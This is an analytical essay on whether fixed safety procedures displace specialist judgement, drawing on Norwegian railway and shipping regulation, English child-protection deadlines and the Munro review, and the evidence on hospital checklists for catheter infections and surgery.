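The line had no automatic train control, a system that stops a train if the driver fails to brake for a red signal. The traffic controller in Hamar was watching a busier stretch of track, and his control centre had no audible alarm. Red text at the bottom of a screen must have shown the danger from 13:08, but he did not notice it until about 13:11:30. The trains had no radio, only mobile phones, and nobody had entered the phone numbers on the right list. The trains collided at 13:12:35 and caught fire.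 Of the 86 people on board, 19 died.

The head of the traffic safety office warned senior managers about the lack of automatic train control on the Røros line at two meetings in 1995 and in memos in 1996 and 1997, but they did not act. NSB's managing director later told the inquiry that he could not remember receiving the 1996 memo and that he had believed the line was safe.

Almklov and colleagues suggest that senior managers might have listened if the head of safety had kept his pre-1993 rank. But the line had no automatic train control in 1993 either, so the office's direct access to the managing director had not secured it. Almklov and colleagues do not report whether the office had asked for it. Model monopoly also seems a poor explanation for this failure, because a manager does not need railway concepts to understand that a line lacks a device for stopping trains at red signals. Lost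 rank, cost or neglect would explain the inaction better.

The inquiry blamed the absence of systematic safety management. It found that the Rail Administration had neither analysed nor followed up serious deficiencies on the Røros line, some of which were well known. The railway had supposedly learned from incidents, but the inquiry concluded that even this had not worked properly. As a result, the railway would discover basic weaknesses on a stretch of line only when an accident happened there.

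This diagnosis is plausible, but an accident could hardly have contradicted it. Almklov and colleagues make the general point that every accident appears to confirm a very simple model of safety management, in which a company finds its hazards and then controls them, because either the company missed a hazard or its controls failed. They also observe that the inquiry's account of safety management was general enough to apply equally well to an oil platform if "petroleum activities" replaced "railway activities".

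The two explanations are compatible, because a specialist identified the hazard and no procedure obliged his superiors to respond. A generic requirement to record every safety warning and have a named manager reply in writing might have helped him more than his old rank did. Åsta is also a poor test of either system, because the safety office had lost its position seven years earlier and the Rail Administration was only beginning to introduce the new arrangements.

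### What the new system changed

After Åsta, safety management received money, recognition and the attention of top managers. The Rail Administration set up a central safety function in October 2000 and issued a new governing document for traffic safety in January 2001. Statens jernbanetilsyn describes both steps as central to the response to its earlier audits and the inquiry's recommendations.

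The Rail Administration also analysed the risks on every section of the railway and of many technical and organisational changes. Almklov and colleagues found that these analyses improved some decisions. In several cases they forced managers to clarify who would be responsible for what before reorganising, or to change the layout of a new station. The old rulebook covered running trains, so following it would not necessarily have led managers to consider these issues.

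Maintenance specialists and other technical staff found the new system too general to guide their daily work. They tried to comply with the Safety Handbook but continued to rely on their own knowledge. This is evidence against widespread displacement of specialist knowledge, at least in routine work. Almklov and colleagues accept that this knowledge was still used and needed to run the railway, but argue that it lost status, attention and influence.

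The Rail Administration's attempt to rewrite its traffic rules is the clearest example of the limits of the generic approach. The work began in January 2000 with a plan to derive the rules from a risk analysis, in line with the new system. The project group tried this but did not trust the method to make traffic safe enough, so they drafted a revised set of detailed rules from the existing ones and from what railway staff knew.

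The group still used risk analysis to explore its concerns, check draft rules and look for dangers that a change might create. Researchers have called the procedure "reverse invention". It resembles what Timmermans and Berg found in hospitals, where a standard depended on people who knew how to adapt it. The project group could recognise that the planned method was inadequate because the railway still employed such people. A railway that had stopped training them might have published the rules anyway.

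None of this shows whether railway passengers became safer, and Almklov and colleagues do not try to answer that question. Counting railway deaths would not be enough to answer it. In a meeting recorded by Statens jernbanetilsyn, the Rail Administration argued that the regulator should consider other forms of transport, because people can choose between them. If safety requirements made trains more expensive and passengers switched to a more dangerous form of transport, railway deaths could fall while total deaths rose.

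### The ISM Code and the consultants

The International Safety Management (ISM) Code is shipping's equivalent of the railway regulations. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted it in the 1990s after inquiries into ferry disasters found management failures. The Code became mandatory for some ships in 1998 and for almost all international shipping by 2002. It requires each shipowner to have a safety management system that includes a safety policy, procedures for operating ships safely, and clear lines of communication between ship and shore.

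The Code is short and leaves the details to shipowners. An industry leaflet said its purpose was to move from "unthinking" compliance to "thinking" self-regulation. But many small Norwegian shipowners did not know how to build a system that would satisfy it, and turned to consultants. One captain told Almklov and colleagues that he and his consultant had tried to keep their system as small and clear as possible. It started at about 43 pages, but by the time of the interview he could no longer say how long it was.

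Almklov and colleagues drew on two projects that included about 80 interviews with seafarers and around 300 hours of observation on cargo ships. Many of those they quote felt powerless in discussions of safety. An employee of a shipping association complained that boats carrying sand along the coast, with crews of fewer than five, came under the same regulations as oil tankers. Another said it was impossible to argue against safety.

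Consultants had mixed incentives, since they could lose the next contract by making a system simple enough for the crew to maintain, and could save work by selling similar systems to every client. Norway had also delegated certification under the Code to five companies that themselves offered consultancy on safety management systems. Almklov and colleagues do not accuse the consultants of bad faith, and they did not measure whether consultants made systems longer.

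The shipping association responded by setting up a unit to help its members write simpler procedures. In Bråten's terms, this brought in a rival source of knowledge. The unit's staff thought they could summarise very simply what a shipowner needed to know about the Code, which suggests that shipowners had some freedom they were not using.

The interviews give good evidence of how some seafarers experienced the Code, but not of how common their experience was. Almklov and colleagues analysed only the interviews that dealt directly with their topic. Some of the people they quote also represented shipowners, who have an interest in lighter regulation.

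### Fewer injuries and more ship accidents

Størkersen, Antonsen and Kongsvik (2016), in *One size fits all*, tried to connect the Code with accident figures for passenger ships in Norwegian waters. The Norwegian Maritime Authority's figures show opposite trends for accidents to people and accidents to ships.

| | Personal injuries | Ship accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Number reported, 2000–2014 | 2,704 | 938 |
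| Trend | Falling | Rising |
| What counts | An injury causing at least 72 hours of sick leave | Damage to a vessel or its loss |
| Typical examples | Falls, burns and crushed fingers during loading, cooking, mooring or maintenance | Groundings, fires, and collisions with quays or bridges |

Only 281 of the injuries, about 10 per cent, were related to ship accidents, and only 15 happened on the bridge during navigation. The trends were similar when adjusted for the number of registered vessels.

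To explain the difference, Størkersen and colleagues used interviews with 19 people from the national maritime authorities and 28 from companies running high-speed passenger craft, 16 of them crew. Many crew members approved of rules on protective equipment, rest periods and emergency drills. One with 17 years' service said there had been no emergency training when he was young. Some also thought the paperwork had made them think more systematically about danger. Such procedures cost shipowners little and fit seafarers' own idea of good work, so the researchers conclude that the Code may have helped to reduce injuries.

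Navigation was different. One company's procedures required the navigator to concentrate entirely on sailing, keep irrelevant people off the bridge and stay off the phone in difficult waters. But the company also expected him to take calls from customers, answer managers' emails, find replacements for sick crew and fill in logs. The researchers suggest that the Code's paperwork added to these distractions, while competition prevented companies from hiring more crew. Norwegian counties generally award ferry contracts to the cheapest qualified bidder, and most of them fine operators whose boats run late.

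The Code's contribution to ship accidents is therefore hard to separate from that of competition. A small crew on a tight schedule might run aground more often even with no paperwork. Størkersen and colleagues also mention automation and changes in reporting as possible causes, though they doubt that these explain all of the difference. They did not ask interviewees about the two types of accident, and made the connection themselves afterwards. The interviews covered high-speed craft, whereas the figures covered all passenger ships. Norway had applied the Code to passenger ships since 1995, but the figures begin in 2000, so they cannot show what changed when the Code was introduced.

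The interviews are more informative about specialist judgement. One company's system set a course for every scheduled route without allowing for wind or current. Experienced navigators still used their own judgement to choose a course, which broke the rules. If a ship then ran aground, the navigator would have to explain why he had departed from the procedure.

Some seafarers said that following instructions made them "dumber", but nobody had tested whether younger navigators were worse at choosing a course. The effect on professional standing was uneven. Crew members felt that the office no longer served the ship, while some safety managers ashore found that the Code helped them defend their budgets.

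Having no specific rule could also be dangerous. One regulator recalled that fishermen used to fall into the sea and could not climb back on board. When he asked why the boats had no ladders, he learned that owners had not bought any because no rule required it. A prescriptive rule about ladders would have been crude, but it might have saved lives.

### How light regulation led to heavy internal rules

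The Code is short, so something else must explain the thick binders on ships. *How deregulation can become overregulation* (Størkersen, Thorvaldsen and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews with ten ship navigators and 35 employees of salmon-farming companies. Regulations in both industries require companies to have a safety management system but let them design it themselves. The paper identifies three mechanisms that make these systems grow.

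Companies write standard procedures and checklists partly to make work auditable, as Power's theory would predict. Moving fish or bringing a boat alongside in bad weather depends on circumstances and otherwise leaves few records.

Another mechanism is managers' fear of liability. A manager at a fish farm said that if an accident happened during a task that had no procedure, "one gets hung". Companies therefore wrote down things that everyone already knew, such as the need for a licence to drive a forklift. Another manager, who was responsible for the procedures, did not expect staff to read them, but they could still protect the company.

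Audits also encouraged companies to accumulate generic procedures. Shipowners bought ready-made systems because auditors would recognise the format, even when the consultant had written the procedures for a much larger ship. One chief officer recalled replacing a few simple sheets with 23 binders, though his crew later cut the system down. When an auditor recorded a fault, companies often added a procedure, which was an easy way to close the case. They had less reason to remove old ones.

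Audits were also less uniform than their standard format implied. Interviewees said they prepared differently for each auditor. One auditor, who had lived through a serious chemical accident as a factory manager, concentrated on chemicals, while others had different priorities. Auditors' own experience therefore still influenced the results. It may have helped them catch some hazards that a fixed list would have missed, but it gave companies less of the consistency that standardisation is supposed to provide.

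The researchers acknowledge that their material is negatively skewed, because they analysed only what interviewees said about excessive regulation and left out the favourable accounts. Even in the full set of interviews, though, only one company had a simple system that its employees liked, and very few other people were fond of safety management. One fish-farm manager, however, said that his company's internal rules were stricter than the government's and that this was best for the workers.

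These mechanisms operate between the regulator and the ship, so shortening the Code would probably not reduce the paperwork on board. A regulator might achieve more by training auditors to ask companies to remove useless procedures. Some Norwegian regulators told Størkersen, Antonsen and Kongsvik that they already used audits to suggest what companies could leave out.

### What the writers of standards intend

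The people who write standards may not want them to replace expert judgement. *The three chairs* (Hayes and colleagues, 2026) examines interviews with the chairs of three committees that write risk management standards, one in Australia and two in Norway. All three regarded their standard as a framework, not a prescribed method. They wanted it to make risk management rigorous while leaving room for expert judgement and local adaptation. They also wanted users to reflect on how uncertain a risk analysis is, and hoped to influence senior managers as well as the specialists who apply the standard.

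This supports Timmermans and Epstein's view that the effects of a standard depend partly on who designs it. But three chairs are a small sample, and they have reason to describe their own standards as flexible. Interviews about a standard's purpose also cannot show how engineers and auditors use the finished document. The ISM Code's drafters had similar aims, yet some captains still received procedures written for another kind of ship.

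## Child protection in England: deadlines, forms and the Munro review

In English child protection, central government wrote the procedures, whereas Norwegian shipowners wrote most of their own, often with a consultant's help. From 2000 the government set deadlines for assessing children who might need help or protection, and it later prescribed the forms and the software. It withdrew many of these requirements after a critical review in 2011.

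### A death that procedures might have prevented

Victoria Climbié died in a London hospital on 25 February 2000, aged eight, after months of abuse by her great-aunt and the great-aunt's boyfriend. Both received life sentences for her murder. The government asked Lord Laming, a former chief inspector of social services, to hold a public inquiry. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Victoria Climbié dies*, his report suggested that the agencies involved had at least 12 chances to save her.

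*The Victoria Climbié Inquiry* (Laming, 2003) concluded that nobody in the key agencies had followed some fairly straightforward procedures for a child at risk. A family friend had twice contacted social services about Victoria and asked to remain anonymous. *The Chiasmus of Design* (Wastell, White and Broadhurst) notes that one bias Laming identified was treating anonymous calls as malicious.

This is a good argument for fixed criteria. A social worker who has to see the child cannot dismiss a call because of who made it, and a manager can check that the visit took place. *'A disgraceful catalogue of failure'* (Laurance, 2003) reported that Laming made 108 recommendations, including a new framework of safeguards.

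The Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *A management solution to keeping children safe* argued that the evidence did not support Laming's analysis, and that his recommendations were likely to be ineffective or harmful. Munro (2011), in *The Munro Review of Child Protection*, later pointed out that the inquiry had found 13 documents setting out policies, procedures and guidance for staff. It was not clear that more rules would help staff who were not using the existing ones.

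The assessment deadlines predated Laming's report. They came from the Framework for the Assessment of Children in Need and their Families, which the government issued in 2000. Munro explains that it was a response to research, which had found that professionals concentrated on investigating alleged incidents of abuse and paid too little attention to a child's overall care. Most investigations led to no further action, and many parents with problems such as domestic violence or mental illness got no help. The Framework was an attempt to look at the whole child, and Laming's inquiry then made a prompt first assessment seem even more important.

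### One referral under the rules

In an invented example, a woman rings the council to say that the boy next door, who is about four, is often alone in the evenings. She will not give her name. The steps that follow are those of the late 2000s.

The council's children's services department has one day to decide how to respond and to log its decision. It can take no further action, refer the caller to another agency, or begin an initial assessment. If it has reason to suspect serious harm, the Children Act 1989 requires a formal child protection enquiry.

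The department has seven days to complete an initial assessment, and it has to see the boy in that time. The social worker also contacts people who know him, such as staff at his nursery or his health visitor, a nurse who checks on young children. She records her findings on a standard form, typically ten pages long, with more than twenty free-text boxes on subjects such as the child's "self-care skills". If the boy has a sister, she needs a separate record.

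The form is part of the Integrated Children's System, a national computer system that takes the social worker through the steps and keeps a record that managers can audit. Each entry locks after 24 hours, and she then needs special permission to correct a mistake. In one authority, a traffic-light display showed staff how much time they had left on each case.

If the boy's situation needs a closer look, the department does a more detailed core assessment. Munro found that a different social worker often carried out this assessment and started from the beginning.

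The government also set performance targets for the assessments. In one authority, senior managers planned to print weekly graphs of how well staff met their targets, and tables of individual failures. Councils also had to satisfy Ofsted, which inspects children's services as well as schools. Under its published guidance, inspectors were to consider the quality of an assessment and whether the response suited the particular child. But front-line staff told Munro that inspection was mostly about process. She thought they had misunderstood, but also that people's behaviour depends partly on how they think they are being judged. Inspection could therefore have encouraged the wrong priorities even if Ofsted's criteria were sound.

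Most of these requirements make sense on their own. The one-day limit stops the record of the neighbour's call from sitting unread, and the seven-day limit means that somebody should see the boy soon. But a manager can tell whether an assessment was on time much more easily than whether it was right, which requires knowing a good deal about the family.

### How social workers met the deadlines

Karen Broadhurst, Sue White and their colleagues began observing this system in 2007. They studied 15 assessment teams in five local authorities, four in England and one in Wales. They spent about 240 days observing staff and reading case files, and held 60 interviews and 10 focus groups. *Performing 'initial assessment'* (Broadhurst, Wastell and colleagues, 2010) argues that unchangeable deadlines and excessive audit requirements drove social workers to take shortcuts. Wastell and colleagues describe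 the same project in a companion paper.

Departments in England each received an average of 306 referrals a month in 2006–07, or about 15 every working day. In all but one of the areas studied, teams received more than they could manage. One team leader said she had 50 contacts in her inbox to clear by the end of the day, and that "We are looking to close cases not open them".

Such a team would probably have given the neighbour's call little weight. Staff routinely classed anonymous referrals as malicious, an assumption Laming had criticised. They also took no further action on many children over 13, reasoning that anyone who had lived with a problem for that long must be resilient. In one area, the first two reports of domestic violence in a household led only to a letter to the parents, and a social worker visited after the third.

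Staff also took shortcuts on cases that reached an initial assessment. Some social workers did not wait to speak to a child's school if it was closed for the holidays. A manager told one social worker that the question on the form was only whether the child had been seen, so she could answer yes if a teacher had seen him. The social worker thought this defeated the purpose of an assessment.

Staff in every area had also independently discovered "front and backing", filling in the first and last pages of the form and skipping the pages about the child. Others pasted the same text into siblings' records. The researchers read 65 children's records in one area and found it very difficult to get a picture of any child from them.

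Social workers still decided whether a child was safe, but the seven-day deadline meant they might have to decide before they knew enough. In the busiest teams, the deadline also encouraged staff to replace their judgement of a case with crude rules of their own, such as ignoring anonymous callers. These rules were harder to challenge than the official ones because nobody had written them down or tested them.

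Specialists could sometimes resist the deadlines. When a manager asked why an assessment was unfinished, the social worker said she was waiting for a health visitor to ring back. The manager said the answer would not change the outcome, but the social worker disagreed and refused to sign the assessment without it. Other staff marked assessments as complete to meet the target but kept the cases open while they found out more. This practice, which Power calls decoupling, probably protected some children, but it could last only until an inspector noticed.

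There is less evidence about social workers' standing. Managers in one hard-pressed team complained that social workers spent too long on "social chatting" and needed lessons in "diary management". The complaint sounds like the organisational professionalism Evetts describes, in which managers decide what good work is, but it does not show that social workers once had more authority.

The researchers watched people at work, so their evidence is better than interviews alone would have been. But they admit that their tone is deliberately polemical and that they concentrated on teams under pressure. Teams with fewer referrals and more resources coped without relying on risky shortcuts in the same way. The deadlines therefore probably did most damage when workloads were heavy, and some overworked teams would probably have cut corners without any deadlines. The study included no teams without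 the deadlines, so it cannot separate the effects of deadlines and workload.

*An exemplary scheme*, an evaluation of four pilot sites, found substantial difficulties with the statistics the software was supposed to supply and with its effect on how social workers spent their time. In 2008 the trade union Unison reported that staff were avoiding the system whenever they could get away with it.

By then a 17-month-old known as Baby P had died in Haringey, one of the London boroughs whose social services had failed Victoria Climbié. Newspapers blamed the computer system for keeping social workers away from families. A single death could not show that the system had done this, just as Victoria's could not show that social workers needed stricter deadlines.

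### Munro's case against compliance

In June 2010 a new government asked Eileen Munro, a professor at the London School of Economics, to review child protection in England. Her final report appeared in May 2011. She thought it helped that her review, unlike most earlier reforms, had not followed a public outcry.

Munro drew on about 550 responses to a survey of practitioners, meetings with 250 children and young people, visits to councils, and research on errors in medicine and aviation. She also cited the ethnography, and White and Wastell advised the review, so the review and the ethnography should not count as independent confirmation of each other.

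Munro argued that rules accumulate because of how people respond when a child dies. Knowing the outcome, they tend to overestimate how visible the danger was. The inquiry blames human error, and the government adds procedures and monitors more closely. Each addition may be sensible, but nobody considers the total. The main statutory guidance on how agencies should cooperate, *Working Together to Safeguard Children*, was 55 times as long in 2010 as it had been in 1974. The public was astonished to learn that by 2009 some social workers were spending as much as four-fifths of their time on paperwork.

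Managers had a reason to go along with this. They cannot guarantee that a child will be safe, but they can make sure staff follow procedures and keep records. If everyone agrees that this is good practice, managers have a defence when something goes wrong. The Norwegian fish farmers who wrote procedures to protect themselves from blame reasoned the same way.

Munro thought procedures were essential when people from several agencies had to work together at short notice, and helpful to novices and to experienced staff who had been interrupted. But she objected that people can follow a procedure without understanding it, and that no procedure covers every family. For example, a social worker may complete every step of a visit and learn nothing because she does not know how to talk to a frightened child.

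Munro concluded from this that a culture of compliance stifles expertise. She also linked the growth of procedures to less time spent with families, lower job satisfaction and higher staff turnover. If experienced people leave, novices have fewer colleagues to learn from. Wastell and colleagues had noticed that hurried practices were becoming normal, especially among newer staff.

All this makes a loss of skill plausible, but nobody had tested this by giving earlier and later social workers the same cases to assess. Munro describes another possible cause, that promotion took good social workers away from families too early in their careers. The mistakes in Victoria's case date from before the deadlines could have had much effect, so skill may not have been high to begin with.

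### What Munro wanted to keep

Munro recommended removing the distinction between initial and core assessments, along with the deadlines for each. She also wanted to end nationally designed assessment forms, national performance indicators for assessments and nationally prescribed computer systems. Councils would still have to act promptly, but they would consider the whole period from when a child first needs help to when the child receives it.

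Munro wanted outside scrutiny to continue, but with inspectors arriving unannounced, observing social workers' visits and talking to children. Councils would still publish data, but treat them as a reason to ask questions. If a council removes few children from their parents, for instance, its social workers may be skilled at making homes safe or bad at recognising danger.

Other recommendations were meant to raise social workers' standing. Every council would appoint a principal social worker who still worked with families and could report the views of front-line staff to managers, and a chief social worker would advise the government.

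Munro's approach has a weakness where professional standards are low. She proposed that a decision about risk should be consistent with what similar professionals would have decided in the same circumstances. This is fair to a careful social worker who leaves a child at home because she judges the danger to be small, and turns out to be wrong, but it would also excuse a careless one whose colleagues were just as careless. Laming had found failings in every agency he examined. Inspections and regular feedback from children might reveal such carelessness, so Munro warned the government not to adopt some of her reforms without the others.

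The Social Work Action Network's *Critical observations on the Munro Review of Child Protection* objected that the review gave social workers more responsibility without reducing their caseloads or giving them more time and support. The ethnography supports this, since the better-resourced teams had managed the deadlines more safely. A social worker with too many cases may use her new discretion to decide which ones get less attention.

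### Relaxing the deadlines

Between March and September 2011 the government allowed eight local authorities to try more flexible assessments. They included Cumbria, Knowsley and the London boroughs of Hackney and Westminster. The first authorities most often asked to be exempt from the deadlines. In Knowsley and Westminster, the exemption let social workers and their managers decide how to balance speed against accuracy in each case.

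Munro published a progress report a year after her review. According to the government's summary, *Munro child protection reforms welcomed but pace needs to be accelerated*, the trial authorities said flexibility had encouraged more thoughtful work and clearer priorities. This is weak evidence, because they were describing their own performance and several had asked to take part. They may also have been better run than other councils to begin with.

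In the same progress report, Munro said she believed that many managers and social workers now had the confidence to use their judgement, but she was concerned that some were unsure how to use it. Years of following procedures might have left them out of practice, or they might never have had the skill.

The government also commissioned an independent evaluation from the Childhood Wellbeing Research Centre (2012), which examined the effect on practice and on services' responses to children at risk. According to a follow-up study, *The impact of more flexible assessment practices*, the 2012 findings were part of the evidence for the 2013 edition of *Working Together*.

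That edition replaced the two assessments with one but kept deadlines. Departments had one working day to decide how to respond to a referral and 45 working days to finish the assessment. The neighbour's call would still get a quick decision, but the social worker would no longer have to reach a conclusion about the boy after a single visit. Each council also had to publish its own protocol for assessments, which moved some of the work of writing criteria from central to local government.

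National standards later returned in a looser form. The 2023 edition of *Working Together* kept the 45-day limit and added practice standards for the agencies that protect children. A new national framework set out the outcomes that children's social care should achieve. These standards are closer to Black's broad principles than to the old seven-day deadline, because an inspector needs to understand the work to judge whether a council meets them.

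### Whether either regime protected children

Neither the ethnography nor the trial authorities' account shows whether children were safer with the deadlines or without them. The closest evidence comes from the case files that Wastell and colleagues read. They commonly found that a child had several initial assessments, each about something more serious than the last, before the department took up the case. Closing the earlier assessments may have left these children in danger for longer. But the researchers do not report how many children this happened to or what became of them, and it could also have happened under a slower system.

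Removing the deadlines also carried risks. Contributors to Munro's review stressed that speed matters more for babies, who can suffer lasting harm from a few months of neglect. Waiting for complete information may leave a baby in danger, just as closing the case too soon may.

Munro considered the local rate of abuse and neglect the best indicator of how well a system protects children, but noted that it is hard to measure accurately because so much abuse is hidden. Reported cases might rise because more children were being hurt or because social workers had become better at finding those who were. Deaths are easier to count, but they are rare and can follow even a good decision. A count of deaths also leaves out children whom social workers wrongly removed from homes where they would have been safe.

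After the 2011 exemptions, researchers could have counted how many of the children whose cases the eight authorities closed were referred again within a year with more serious problems. They could have compared this with figures from similar councils that still had the deadlines, to account for changes affecting the whole country. Choosing the eight at random from a longer list of volunteers would have made the comparison fairer. Repeat referrals are an imperfect measure, since some harmed children never come to anyone's attention again, but they would have shown more about how the children fared than the share of forms completed on time.

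## Medicine: checklists and targets measured against patient outcomes

Hospitals can count some harms much more reliably than children's services can. A blood test can reveal an infection, and a death within 30 days of an operation is hard to overlook. This has let researchers compare how patients fared with and without fixed criteria, and some of these comparisons are the strongest evidence that criteria prevent harm.

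### Five steps for inserting a catheter

A central venous catheter is a narrow tube that runs into a large vein, with its tip close to the heart. Intensive care staff use it to give drugs and fluids, but it can let bacteria into the blood. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) cites estimates that the resulting infections may kill up to 28,000 intensive care patients a year in the United States.

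Their programme covered 103 intensive care units, most in Michigan, where they had 85 per cent of the state's intensive care beds. It promoted five procedures that federal guidelines already recommended: washing hands, using full sterile barriers such as gowns and drapes, cleaning the skin with the disinfectant chlorhexidine, avoiding the groin as a catheter site if possible, and removing catheters that a patient no longer needed. Few doctors would have disputed any of these procedures, but doctors did not always follow them.

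A checklist was one of several ways to change that. In each unit, a doctor and a nurse led the effort and trained their colleagues. The units stocked a cart with everything needed to insert a catheter, and staff stopped anyone who skipped a step, except in emergencies. Teams received their infection figures every month. The researchers also asked hospital chief executives to stock chlorhexidine, which only 13 of the 67 hospitals had included in their catheter kits. Six weeks later, 56 had it in stock.

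The mean infection rate fell from 7.7 per 1,000 catheter-days (one patient with a catheter for one day) to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. The median fell from 2.7 to zero within three months, so at least half of the units reported no infections for that period. After adjusting for hospital size and type, Pronovost and colleagues estimated a 66 per cent reduction (95 per cent confidence interval 50 to 77). A follow-up of 90 of the units, *Sustaining reductions in catheter related bloodstream infections in Michigan intensive care units*, found a mean rate of 1.1 after three years.

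The study had no control group, because every unit wanted to take part and to choose its own starting date. Of the 103 units, 48 provided no figures from before the programme, although the results for units with complete figures were at least as good. Nobody checked how often staff followed the five steps. Hospital infection-control staff who did not work for the units counted the infections, which makes it less likely that enthusiastic teams stopped reporting them.

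Later research supports the result. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison in which deaths in hospital fell more in 95 of the programme's hospitals than in 364 others in the region, although deaths within 30 days did not fall more. It also cites a trial elsewhere that randomly assigned hospitals to the programme and found that infections fell faster than the existing trend.

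The checklist took few decisions away from doctors. They still decided whether a patient needed a catheter, and because the checklist said to avoid the groin only "if possible", they could use it when they had to. But they lost the freedom to skip steps, and a nurse could now stop a doctor who tried. This lowered doctors' standing a little and raised nurses', and patients seem to have been much better off.

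### Why a checklist may not have been enough

Newspapers and hospital managers often credited the checklist alone for the programme's results. Bosk, Dixon-Woods and colleagues, including Pronovost, objected in *Reality check for checklists* (2009) that the programme had been a complex effort to change culture and organisations. One of the essay's examples, reported in Penn Today's *Hospital Checklists Need a Reality Check, According to Penn Collaborative Study*, is a 17-year-old girl who died in 2003 after surgeons transplanted an organ of the wrong blood type, even though the hospital had checklists for blood type.

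In *Explaining Michigan*, Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues (2011) tried to work out what else had mattered. Units joined partly because others were joining. Regular meetings and conference calls then linked them in a community that expected its members to improve. Staff came to see infections as a problem they could solve together rather than an unavoidable consequence of intensive care. Monthly figures exposed units that lagged, and the leaders occasionally threatened sanctions.

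Hospitals that copied only the checklist might therefore get little from it. The researchers compare this to Richard Feynman's story of islanders who built imitation runways and waited for cargo planes to land.

This explanation is plausible, but it was developed afterwards, and nobody had observed the units at work. Two of its five authors had led the programme. The original study did not separate the effects of the checklist, the meetings and the monthly figures, so it cannot show how much the community added. *Optimising the community-based approach to healthcare improvement* notes that teams could choose the order of the interventions and adapt the format of the tools, which may also have helped them feel that the programme was theirs.

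England tried to repeat the programme between 2009 and 2011 in more than 200 intensive care units. The adult units ended with 1.48 infections per 1,000 catheter-days, almost exactly Michigan's rate. But the units joined in four groups, and those still waiting were improving as fast as those already taking part. Infections that patients caught outside intensive care, which the programme did not target, were also falling at the same rate. In a simple before-and-after study, the English programme would probably have looked like a success.

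Dixon-Woods and her colleagues spent about 910 hours observing 19 of the units, 17 of which took part in the programme. One of the 17 changed radically, five strengthened work they were already doing, and 11 changed little. The government had been promoting almost the same procedures since 2007, often in ways that staff found coercive, and some saw the programme as one more order. One consultant (a senior hospital doctor) said it "was dumped on top of us from above". In another unit, somebody crossed out the programme's name, *Matching Michigan*, on a file and wrote "Exceeding Michigan".

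The lack of ownership may explain why the programme added so little, but it did not stop staff from following good practice. Dixon-Woods and colleagues found the recommended procedures in wide use in all 19 units, including the two outside the programme, although only two of the 17 participating units consistently used the checklist while inserting catheters. The first group of units had also started with a mean rate of 3.7, less than half of Michigan's, perhaps partly because of the unpopular government campaign. Comparisons with Michigan are rough because the English units chose their own methods of collecting data.

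Leaving the decision to a specialist was not always safer. A junior doctor told the researchers that he had inserted catheters wearing gloves but no other protective clothing, because the consultant on duty did it that way and would not allow any other method. In the unit that changed most, the senior doctors had nurses watch them insert catheters to show everyone that the rules applied to senior doctors too.

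### A checklist in the operating theatre

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud at three points: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the theatre. Some items concern a single fact, such as whether the patient has an allergy or whether the sponge count is complete. Others only prompt a conversation. For example, the surgeon has to describe any critical steps she expects, which the list does not specify.

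*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a test of the checklist in eight hospitals, in cities from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. The study followed 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced and 3,955 afterwards. The rate of death in hospital fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the share of patients with a major complication from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent.

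At one hospital, complications fell from 21.4 to 5.5 per cent. The share of patients given antibiotics at the right time had risen from 30 to 96 per cent, which would explain much of the improvement. Another hospital, in a high-income country, was already carrying out all six measured safety steps for 94 per cent of patients, and that figure did not change. Complications there still fell from 11.6 to 7.0 per cent. Better conversation within the team might explain this, but so might something unrelated to the checklist.

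Haynes and colleagues considered whether staff had worked more carefully because they knew they were being studied, which is called the Hawthorne effect. The results were similar whether or not a data collector was in the room, but staff knew about the study either way. The researchers also kept the study under a year to limit the influence of long-term trends, but without comparison hospitals they could not rule out other changes during that time. In the four hospitals in high-income countries, the death rate fell from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance.

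### No clear gain in Ontario

From July 2010, Ontario required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared about 109,000 operations in the three months before each of 101 hospitals adopted a checklist with about 106,000 in the three months after.

The adjusted risk of death fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, and the risk of a complication from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent. Neither change was statistically significant. The confidence interval for the odds of death ranged from a 20 per cent reduction to a 3 per cent increase. The checklist may therefore have saved some lives in Ontario, but the interval excludes anything close to the near-halving of deaths in the eight hospitals.

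Weak implementation is one explanation. In *The Checklist Conundrum*, an editorial published with the study, the patient safety researcher Lucian Leape argued that Ontario's hospitals had probably not really used the checklist, despite reporting very high compliance. A nurse can tick the box for a team briefing while the surgeon is still washing his hands. This is the decoupling that Power described, and it happened in the English intensive care units. But if compliance figures cannot be trusted, confirming Leape's explanation would require observers in operating theatres, and the Ontario study had none.

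Bias in the earlier study is another explanation. Eight hospitals that volunteer for an international project, with an investigator and a full-time data collector at each site, may improve for many reasons besides the checklist. The Ontario study also compared outcomes before and after the checklist was introduced, so it shared some of these weaknesses, but it covered nearly all the operations in a large province. Its administrative records probably missed many complications, but that is a much less convincing explanation for why it did not detect a fall in deaths.

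Clinicians' loss of ownership might also have mattered, since Ontario's hospitals had to report their use of the checklist whether or not surgeons believed in it. A later study in South Carolina fits this view. *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (Haynes et al., 2017) found that the death rate within 30 days of surgery fell from 3.38 to 2.84 per cent in 14 hospitals that completed a voluntary checklist programme, and rose slightly in 44 others. But hospitals that volunteer for a long programme and finish it may be better managed than the rest. Ownership is also hard to separate from implementation, because staff who resent a checklist are more likely to fill it in carelessly.

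A Norwegian trial dealt with some of these problems by randomising the order in which surgical departments at two hospitals adopted the checklist. Haugen and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, reported that complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 per cent. Deaths fell from 1.6 to 1.0 per cent, but this change was not statistically significant.

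| Programme | How sites came to use the criteria | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan catheters | Volunteered | Before and after | Infections down 66 per cent |
| English catheters | Joined a government agency's programme | Groups joined in stages | No clear gain over the existing trend |
| Eight-hospital surgery | Chosen as pilot sites | Before and after | Deaths from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent |
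| Ontario surgery | Government required public reporting | Before and after | Deaths from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, possibly chance |
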